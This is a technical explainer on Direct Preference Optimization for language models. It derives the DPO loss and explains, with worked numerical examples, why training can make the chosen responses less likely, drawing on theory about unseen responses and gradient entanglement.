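# Why DPO can make preferred responses less likely, and how the Hamming distance between chosen and rejected responses matters

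## How DPO trains a model on pairs of responses

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains language models on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A person or another model has judged the chosen response to be the better of the two. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on a fixed set of pairs, using an ordinary loss function.

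DPO remains a standard part of post-training, the work that turns a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant. *WildTrace* (2026) lists it as one of three typical methods, along with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) fully documents the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, which go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Mistral AI's small models use a variant of DPO as their last stage, according to *Ministral 3* (2026). For image generation, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compares ten technical reports from April 2025 to April 2026 and finds that their reinforcement learning stage has settled on DPO and a second algorithm, GRPO. Some recipes still use a separate reward model, including the one in *Rufus-Air* (2026).

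### Tokens, logits and the probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary to come next. To write a response, the model draws one token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $n$ tokens is therefore a product:

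$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ is its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and $y_{<k}$ is the tokens before position $k$. Taking the natural logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the response has probability 0.04, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 0.22 − 2.30, or about −3.22.

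Any particular long response is very improbable. If a response has 300 tokens, each with probability 0.5, its log-probability is about −208. The change in log-probability is what matters in training. Because the scale is logarithmic, a fall of 10 makes the response about 22,000 times less likely.

Two components produce the next-token probabilities, in the description that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use for their analysis. A neural network reads the prompt and the tokens so far and computes a vector from them, the hidden embedding $h$. It changes with every token of context. The model also stores one vector $W_z$ for each token $z$ in the vocabulary, the token unembedding, which is the same in every context. The inner product of the two vectors is the token's score, or logit. In the largest model of *Ministral 3*, both kinds of vector have 5,120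 entries, and the vocabulary holds about 131,000 tokens. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y_{<k})=\frac{\exp\langle W_z,h\rangle}{\sum_{v}\exp\langle W_v,h\rangle}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1, so no token can gain probability unless others lose it. The same is true of whole responses.

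### Gradient steps and supervised fine-tuning

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the training examples. The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$, records for each parameter how quickly the loss rises as that parameter grows. A gradient step moves every parameter a little the opposite way:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$$

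The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and a small enough step lowers the loss. Because fine-tuning typically uses small learning rates, Razin and colleagues study the limit of infinitely small steps, where the loss can only go down. But a step that lowers the loss also changes every other quantity that depends on the same parameters, including the probabilities of responses that appear nowhere in the training data.

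Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest case. The developer collects good responses and uses $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ as the loss, so each step raises the log-probability of the example. For a single token, the gradient step raises the target token's logit in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is its current probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. Suppose the middle token of the three above is the target, and a step of size 1 acts on the logits directly. The logits move from 2, 1 and 0 to about 1.33, 1.76 and −0.09, and the target's probability rises from 0.24 to 0.55. In a real network the step acts on the parameters that produce the logits, but with one example and a small step the target's probability still rises.

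### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

SFT needs responses worth imitating. Comparisons are often easier to get than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, and they also show what to avoid. In the original DPO recipe, developers sample two responses to each prompt from the SFT model, and people mark the better one. In practice, developers often reuse a public dataset whose responses came from another model.

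Current recipes build these pairs in very different ways. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the developers of the earlier OLMo 2 models sampled candidates from 20 outside models and from intermediate versions of OLMo 2. GPT-4o scored each candidate for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The candidate with the highest average score became the chosen response, and a random one of the others became the rejected response. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used no judge. A model with 32 billion parameters (Qwen3 32B) wrote every chosen response, and a much weaker one with 0.6 billion wrote every rejected response. They chose this method because further SFT on the stronger model's responses made Olmo 3 worse, while training on the contrast between the two models' responses improved it.

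*Ministral 3* describes an online form of DPO, in which the model being trained generates both responses, known as on-policy data, and a reward model ranks them. Standard DPO has no separate reward model, and this variant uses one only to label pairs. The loss keeps the form of DPO with some changes, one of which replaces the hard winner and loser labels with the reward model's estimate of how likely each response is to win.

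To get from comparisons to a loss, DPO needs a statistical model of how they come about. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also underlies the ranking of chess players. The model gives each response a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ to

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

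Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change them. Ordinary RLHF fits a reward model to the data by minimizing $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one.

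### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

Once RLHF has a reward, it looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the average reward of the responses that the model writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model and usually the result of SFT. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

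Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact, that this objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-r/\beta$. Now define a new distribution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

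where $Z(x)$ is the normalizing constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimize is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second part does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best model is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

This formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The useful step is to run it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

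$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward of a response is now a log-ratio, which measures how much more likely the optimal model makes the response than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the terms with $Z(x)$ cancel. What remains is a preference probability made of quantities that a computer can evaluate. Putting the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and asking for the best fit to the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss, here for one pair:

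$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is equivalent to one of this log-ratio form, meaning that the two differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal model, so the substitution loses no generality.

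A rearrangement makes the loss easier to read. Call the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one the margin, $m_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$, and write $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the same difference under the reference model. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

The reference margin is a fixed number for each pair. Training starts from the reference model, so the loss begins at $\log 2$, about 0.69, and falls as the trained model's margin grows. Some developers adjust this formula. For example, the recipe in *Limite 1B* (2026) averages the log-ratios over tokens instead of summing them, so that the loss does not favour shorter or longer responses.

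### What beta does

In the RLHF objective, $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model and rewards of 0, 0 and 1. With $\beta=5$, the optimal model raises the probability of the third response from 0.2 to only 0.23. With $\beta=1$ the probability rises to 0.40, and with $\beta=0.1$ to more than 0.999. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one of their experiments.

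In the DPO loss, $\beta$ multiplies the change in the margin, but it restrains that change less than the derivation suggests. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse a simplified case in which no response occurs in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. In this case, the loss keeps falling as the margin goes to infinity for any positive $\beta$, so changing $\beta$ affects how fast the margin grows but not its limit. This happens because a dataset with a single verdict per pair looks like one in which the chosen response would win every time, and under the Bradley-Terry model a certain win implies an infinite lead in reward. Real networks share parameters between responses, so the result does not carry over exactly, but Fisch and colleagues argue that the case is closer to practice than it looks,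 since models have billions of parameters and datasets usually hold one or a few verdicts per prompt.

### The gradient, and what one would expect from it

Differentiating the loss for one pair gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\Big]$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so it adds the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and subtracts, with the same coefficient, the direction that raises the log-probability of the rejected one. The factor in front of the bracket sets the strength of this update. With $\beta=0.1$, its $\sigma$ part starts at 0.5, drops to 0.27 once the margin has grown by 10, and is below 0.01 once it has grown by 50. The update is strongest for pairs that the model still orders wrongly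 relative to the reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

DPO training often makes the chosen responses in the training data less likely, which Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement. They cite six studies from 2024 in which the chosen and the rejected response both tended to lose probability as training went on. The natural reading of the update, and the explanation Rafailov and colleagues give, is that it makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Their results gave no reason to doubt this. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for RLHF. But a win rate measures the quality of what a model writes, so it doesn't show whether the chosen responses became more likely.

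## Why the DPO loss can improve while the chosen response becomes less likely

To find out whether DPO has made the chosen responses more likely, one has to compare their log-probabilities before and after training. Razin and colleagues build their definition of likelihood displacement on this comparison. Let $\theta_{\text{init}}$ be the model's parameters before preference training and $\theta_{\text{fin}}$ its parameters afterwards, and suppose that training has lowered the loss over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Displacement has occurred on the dataset if

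$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+\mid x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+\mid x)$$

The chosen response $y^+$ in a single pair has become less likely if $\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+\mid x)<\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+\mid x)$. Requiring that the loss also went down rules out runs that failed, for instance from too high a learning rate.

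The dataset version is an average, so it can change in the opposite direction from most of the pairs. If the chosen responses in nine pairs each gain 1 in log-probability and the one in a tenth pair loses 20, the average falls by 1.1. The definition also doesn't specify which responses gain the lost probability, so it covers both benign displacement, where they are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic displacement, where they are much worse. It places no condition on the rejected response either. But when a model trains on a single pair, the loss can fall only if the margin grows, so if the loss falls while the chosen response loses 5 in log-probability, the rejected one must lose more than 5.

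### Different outcomes with the same loss

The DPO loss for a pair depends on the two responses' probabilities only through their ratio. Write $R=\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$ for this ratio and $R_{\text{ref}}$ for the same ratio under the reference model. The margin is the logarithm of $R$, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\log\!\left(1+\Big(\frac{R}{R_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^{-\beta}\right)$$

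As an illustration, suppose that both responses start with a probability of 0.10 and that $\beta$ is 0.1. Here are two ways in which training could end:

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.693 |
| Chosen response gains | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.585 |
| Chosen response loses | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.945 | 0.585 |

In both endings the chosen response is ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is 0.585 in both. But the chosen response's probability doubles in one ending and halves in the other, where the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. The loss would also be 0.585 if the chosen response ended at a probability of one in a million and the rejected one at one in ten million.

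Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves the DPO loss unchanged, a property that Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. In the table, both log-probabilities differ by $\log 4$, about 1.39, between the two endings, so the loss and the strength of the next update are the same. Updates weaken as the margin grows, so if the chosen response has become less likely by the time the margin is large, the loss does little to raise its probability again. Guo and colleagues suggest that the drop begins with forgetting. After pretraining and SFT, both responses are far more likely than meaningless text, so a model that forgets some of what it learned will tend to make both less likely. This explanation is a conjecture about training and does not follow from the loss.

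Raising the chosen response's log-probability by 1 while the rejected response's stays fixed lowers the DPO loss exactly as much as lowering the rejected response's by 1 while the chosen response's stays fixed. A training step that lowers the chosen log-probability by 1 and the rejected one by 3 reduces the loss more than either of these changes.

### Near-perfect losses without the chosen responses

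In the table, the chosen response lost half its probability. Fisch and colleagues ask how far that probability could fall in solutions that minimize the DPO loss. They analyze the simplified case from the previous section, where the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin goes to infinity.

No response occurs in more than one pair, so the model can lower the loss on one pair without raising it on another. Each response also has its own parameter, so the model can set each ratio freely. The paper's Proposition 1 follows: the total loss approaches its minimum only as $R/R_{\text{ref}}$ goes to infinity for every pair.

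Corollary 1 adds the assumption that the reference model gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1. $R_{\text{ref}}$ is then finite, so $R$ must go to infinity. Its numerator, a probability, cannot exceed 1, so its denominator, the probability of the rejected response, must go to zero. The best solutions are exactly those that give zero probability to every rejected response and some positive probability to every chosen one. The amount given to the chosen responses doesn't matter, so nearly all the probability can go to responses outside the dataset.

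The DPO loss can be low even when the chosen responses have become very unlikely. Suppose there are only five possible responses, A to E, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.2. The data contain two preferences, A over B and C over D. One trained model gives A and C 0.45 each and E 0.10. Another gives A and C 0.001 each and E 0.998. In both models, B and D are $10^{20}$ times less likely than A and C respectively. With $\beta=0.1$, both models have a loss of about 0.01 per pair, yet the second writes E almost every time, even though E appears in neither comparison. For responses of 300 tokens, a ratio of $10^{20}$ requires an average difference of only about 0.15 in log-probability per token.

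A large $\beta$ does not exclude such solutions. In the RLHF objective, $\beta$ multiplies a divergence that covers every possible response, so the objective would penalize E's rise from 0.2 to 0.998. In the DPO loss, $\beta$ is only the exponent on $R/R_{\text{ref}}$, so two models with the same ratios have the same loss at every $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ changes how far the margin has to move to reach a given loss. To bring the loss on a pair down to 0.01, the margin must grow by 4.6 if $\beta$ is 1, by 46 if it is 0.1, and by 460 if it is 0.01. A larger $\beta$ can therefore reduce the movement in a training run of fixed length, but it does not direct that movement towards the chosen response.

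The infinite ratios come from having a single verdict per pair. More verdicts can make the target ratio finite, but the loss still constrains only the ratio, so $y^+$ can still become less likely. Suppose four people judge the same pair and three prefer $y^+$. The average loss is then lowest when the model's predicted preference is 75%, and with $\beta=0.1$ this happens when the ratio has grown by a factor of $3^{10}$, about 59,000. Razin and colleagues also found displacement with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO with a fixed, finite target margin.

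Corollary 1 describes where the loss is lowest, but training need not reach the worst of these solutions. If each response has its own logit as its parameter, a gradient step raises the logit of the chosen response, lowers that of the rejected one by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. For the pair that started at 0.10 and 0.10, the chosen response has risen to 0.275 and the rejected one has fallen to 0.0275 by the time their ratio reaches 10. With a single pair and separate logits, the chosen response can only gain probability. For it to lose probability, the update has to act through parameters that the responses share, as they do in a language model. Fisch and colleagues give an example of this in a simple model that only counts words.

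### The responses that the dataset leaves out

The chosen and rejected responses can both become less likely only because other responses can become more likely. If the data compared all possible responses with one another, their probabilities could not all rise or fall together, since they must sum to 1. Real datasets usually contain two responses to a prompt and omit the rest. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) examines how this omission affects the derivation of DPO.

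The derivation in the previous section started from an objective with a KL penalty over all responses. Pipano and colleagues write down a second objective, in which the penalty covers only the set $S_x$ of responses that the dataset contains for the prompt $x$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\sum_{y\in S_x}\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

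This is a poor objective because it doesn't limit how far the model can drift on responses outside the data. The paper's Lemma 1 proves that it still leads to the same DPO loss.

The proof considers a small transfer of probability from the rejected response to the chosen one. At the best solution, neither this transfer nor its reverse can improve the objective, so the two responses must have the same marginal value:

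$$r(x,y^+)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}+1\Big)=r(x,y^-)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}+1\Big)$$

The two $+1$ terms cancel, so the difference between the rewards is $\beta$ times the difference between the log-ratios, as in the original derivation. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss. The argument involves only the chosen and rejected responses, so the loss is the same whether or not the penalty covers other responses.

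Lemma 2 shows that the best solutions of the second objective give every response in the data, chosen or rejected, at most $1/e$ (about 0.37) of its reference probability, which lowers its log-probability by at least 1. To see why, let $t$ be the probability of a response divided by its reference probability. Each response in the data contributes $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,t\log t$ to the penalty. The function $t\log t$ is zero at $t=1$, negative between 0 and 1, and lowest at $t=1/e$. Summed over all responses, such terms can't be negative, because the KL divergence can't. Summed over only a few responses, they can be, so making those responses less likely can reduce the penalty below zero. If a response in the data has $t$ above $1/e$, the model can lower $t$ to $1/e$ and give the freed probability to a response outside the data. This reduces the penalty, and it does not lower the expected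 reward if the outside response has at least as high a reward. Pipano and colleagues credit Asadi and colleagues (2025) with a similar result for DPO alone and extend it to a family of penalties.

They also give a formula for the solution. With $\hat r$ as the highest reward among the unseen responses, it amounts to

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\hat r}{\beta}-1\Big)\qquad\text{for } y\in S_x$$

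whenever these probabilities add up to less than 1. Take the pair from the table once more, with $\beta=0.1$. Let the chosen response be exactly as good as the best unseen one, and let the rejected response have a reward 0.23 lower. The chosen response ends at 0.037, the rejected one at 0.0037, and the best unseen response, or several that tie, takes the remaining 0.96. The ratio is 10 and the loss is 0.585, as before.

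The lemma assumes that for each response in the data, some unseen response has a reward at least as high. Pipano and colleagues consider this mild, since the unseen responses include almost every possible answer. For a chosen response, an equally good rewording satisfies the assumption, because the rewards only need to tie. By the formula, a chosen response gains probability only if its reward exceeds that of every unseen response by more than $\beta$. That could happen when a prompt has very few sensible answers, but it seems very unlikely for an essay or a summary.

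Guo and colleagues locate the problem in the same place by another route. They consider an idealized DPO loss, averaged over all pairs of responses from a sampling distribution $\mu$ that covers every possible response, and prove that it has the same gradient as

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(B(\tfrac12)\,\|\,B(\sigma(r_\theta(y_1)-r_\theta(y_2)))\big)\Big]$$

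Here $s(y)$ is the response's probability of beating a random rival, minus one half, $B(p)$ is the Bernoulli distribution with probability $p$, and $r_\theta$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the trained model to the reference model. The $s(y)$ term raises the log-probability of responses that are better than average. The $B$ term is a regularizer that keeps the model near the reference model, and it is zero only when the two models agree on every response. The regularizer needs no preference labels, so in principle it could be computed over all responses, but standard DPO computes both terms only on the labelled pairs. For a single pair, the regularizer is zero whenever the two log-ratios are equal, even if both responses have become a thousand times less likely. Guo and colleagues prove that with the full regularizer, any optimal solution determines the probabilities themselves and not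 just their ratios. However, the full regularizer sums over all possible responses, which makes it infeasible to compute directly.

Under these theorems, displacement is possible but not inevitable. Lemma 1 links the DPO loss to the objective that penalizes only responses in the data, but the loss is equally linked to the original objective, whose solution keeps the whole model near the reference. Minimizing the loss on a finite set of pairs doesn't determine which of these solutions the model reaches. Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers optimal solutions but not how an optimizer moves. They also designed a loss called SquaredPO to remove the cause of displacement identified in Lemma 2, but chosen responses still lost probability under it, although less than under DPO.

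Their experiments show how persistent the fall can be. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO for four passes over about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. One would expect this from a loss that does little to raise a response's probability once it has fallen. But when they trained a much smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, on a dataset of general instructions, the share was only 35.57%. The loss function was the same, so the difference must come from the model, the data and the details of training.

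### Why some fall is normal

A falling log-probability may also be an ordinary side effect of changing a model at all. Take responses sampled from the reference model and ask how much their log-probability changes on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right]=-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\;\le\;0$$

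This is the divergence from the RLHF objective with the two models swapped, so the average change is never positive. Any training that changes the model's distribution makes the reference model's own samples less likely on average, even if the model improves. In the previous section's example, the best model at $\beta=1$ changes the three responses' probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.37, 0.22 and 0.40. The expected reward, which comes only from the third response, about doubles, while the average log-probability of the reference model's samples falls by 0.095.

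DPO's implicit reward for a response is $\beta$ times the quantity inside the average. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) reports that the choice of reference model makes implicit rewards decline during training. The identity gives one reason to expect this when the training responses come from the reference model. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) also connects changes in log-probability during DPO training to the KL divergence.

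A chosen response can lose probability even under the exact solution of the original RLHF objective, which includes the penalty over all responses. Under that solution, the log-ratio of a response is $r(x,y)/\beta-\log Z(x)$, so a response gains probability only if its reward is above $\beta\log Z(x)$, a kind of average weighted towards the highest rewards. If the rewards in the example are changed to 0, 1 and 3, and the data contain one pair, in which the second response beats the first, the solution lowers the chosen response from 0.30 to 0.15 and the rejected one from 0.50 to 0.09, because the third response has the highest reward and rises to 0.75. This is a reasonable result, since the chosen response is only the better of the two in its pair, and the model may be able to produce a better one.

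But the identity says less about chosen responses than it seems to. In the original recipe, both responses in a pair are samples from the reference model, so the average covers the chosen and the rejected ones together. Let $a^+$ be the average change in log-probability of the chosen responses, $a^-$ that of the rejected ones, and $K$ the KL divergence averaged over prompts. With many pairs, the identity requires that $(a^++a^-)/2=-K$. The average growth of the margin is $g=a^+-a^-$. Solving the two equations for $a^+$ gives

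$$a^+=\frac{g}{2}-K$$

The chosen responses become more likely on average whenever the growth in the margin, $g$, is more than twice the divergence, $K$. Suppose $g=10$. If $K=3$, the chosen responses gain 2 and the rejected ones lose 8. If $K=7$, the chosen ones lose 2 and the rejected ones lose 12. Both outcomes satisfy the identity, so it cannot explain why the chosen responses become less likely in one run and more likely in another.

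Some developers run SFT on the chosen responses of the same dataset before DPO. If they continued until the SFT loss stopped falling, the chosen responses' average log-probability would already be at a maximum, and no small change in the parameters could raise it. Many stop much earlier. Razin and colleagues ran a single pass of SFT in their experiments on one-token responses, which they describe as common practice. They also observed similar drops in the chosen responses' probability in base models that had not gone through SFT, so SFT cannot be the only cause.

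The identity no longer applies when the responses come from other models, as in the OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 recipes. If $\mu$ is the distribution that produced them, their average change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

This is positive if training brings the model closer to $\mu$ and negative if it moves the model further away. When a stronger model wrote the chosen responses, one can apply the formula to those responses alone. A fall in their average log-probability then means the trained model has moved away from the stronger model it was supposed to learn from.

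## When a training step lowers the chosen response: the gradient condition

Whether a DPO step raises or lowers the chosen response depends on two vectors, the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out this dependence for one pair and one small step. Write

$$g^+=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x),\qquad g^-=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$$

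Each vector points in the direction that raises the log-probability of its response fastest, and its length gives the rate. By the formula for the gradient of the DPO loss, one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=C\,(g^+-g^-),\qquad C=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

After a small change in the parameters, a log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with $\Delta\theta$. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the log-probability as a straight line over the length of the step. It gives

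$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\approx C\big(\lVert g^+\rVert^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\lVert g^-\rVert^2\big)$$

The term $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ is the gain in the chosen response's likelihood if the step trained on it alone, as in SFT. The inner product measures the side effect on the chosen response of making the rejected one less likely. If the same parameter changes make both responses more likely, lowering the likelihood of the rejected one also lowers that of the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues call this mutual dependence gradient entanglement. The chosen response becomes less likely when the side effect is larger than the gain, that is, when $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle>\lVert g^+\rVert^2$. Since $C$ is always positive, the learning rate, $\beta$ and the reference model affect how much the likelihoods change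 in this step, but not whether they rise or fall.

Subtracting the second formula from the first gives the change in the margin, $C\,\lVert g^+-g^-\rVert^2$. This is never negative, so the chosen response cannot fall while the rejected one rises. Three cases remain: both rise, both fall, or the chosen response rises while the rejected one falls. The table illustrates them with a chosen gradient of $(1,0)$ and three different rejected gradients. Its last three columns show the changes in units of $C$.

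| Inner product $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ | Example of $g^-$ | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below both $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ and $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ | (0.5, 1) | +0.5 | −0.75 | +1.25 |
| Above $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ | (2, 1) | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Above $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ | (0.5, 0.2) | +0.5 | +0.21 | +0.29 |

If the rejected gradient is $(2,1)$, for example, the inner product is 2 and the squared lengths are 1 and 5. The chosen response's log-probability changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected response's by 2 − 5 = −3. The margin grows by 2, so the loss falls even though both responses become less likely.

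### The direction and length of the gradients

Two gradients can point in exactly the same direction without lowering the chosen response. If $\varphi$ is the angle between them, the chosen response falls only when

$$\lVert g^-\rVert\cos\varphi>\lVert g^+\rVert$$

The left side is the length of the rejected gradient's projection onto the chosen one. If the two gradients are equally long, the chosen response's probability cannot fall, because a cosine is at most 1. For the probability to fall, the rejected gradient must be more than 11% longer than the chosen one if the cosine is 0.9, and more than twice as long if it is 0.5.

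Adding the two first-order formulas instead of subtracting them shows why alignment still matters. The inner products cancel, and the two log-probabilities together change by $C(\lVert g^+\rVert^2-\lVert g^-\rVert^2)$. Combining this with the growth of the margin gives

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\approx\frac{C}{2}\Big(\lVert g^+-g^-\rVert^2-\big(\lVert g^-\rVert^2-\lVert g^+\rVert^2\big)\Big)$$

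When the gradients are nearly the same, $\lVert g^+-g^-\rVert^2$ is close to zero, so a slightly longer rejected gradient is enough to lower the chosen response. With the chosen gradient $(1,0)$ again, a rejected gradient of $(0.1,1.1)$ raises the chosen response's log-probability by 0.9, while one of $(1.1,0.1)$, which has the same length, lowers it by 0.1. In the second case the margin grows by only 0.02. If the gradients didn't change during training, the chosen response would lose 5 in log-probability for every 1 that the margin gained.

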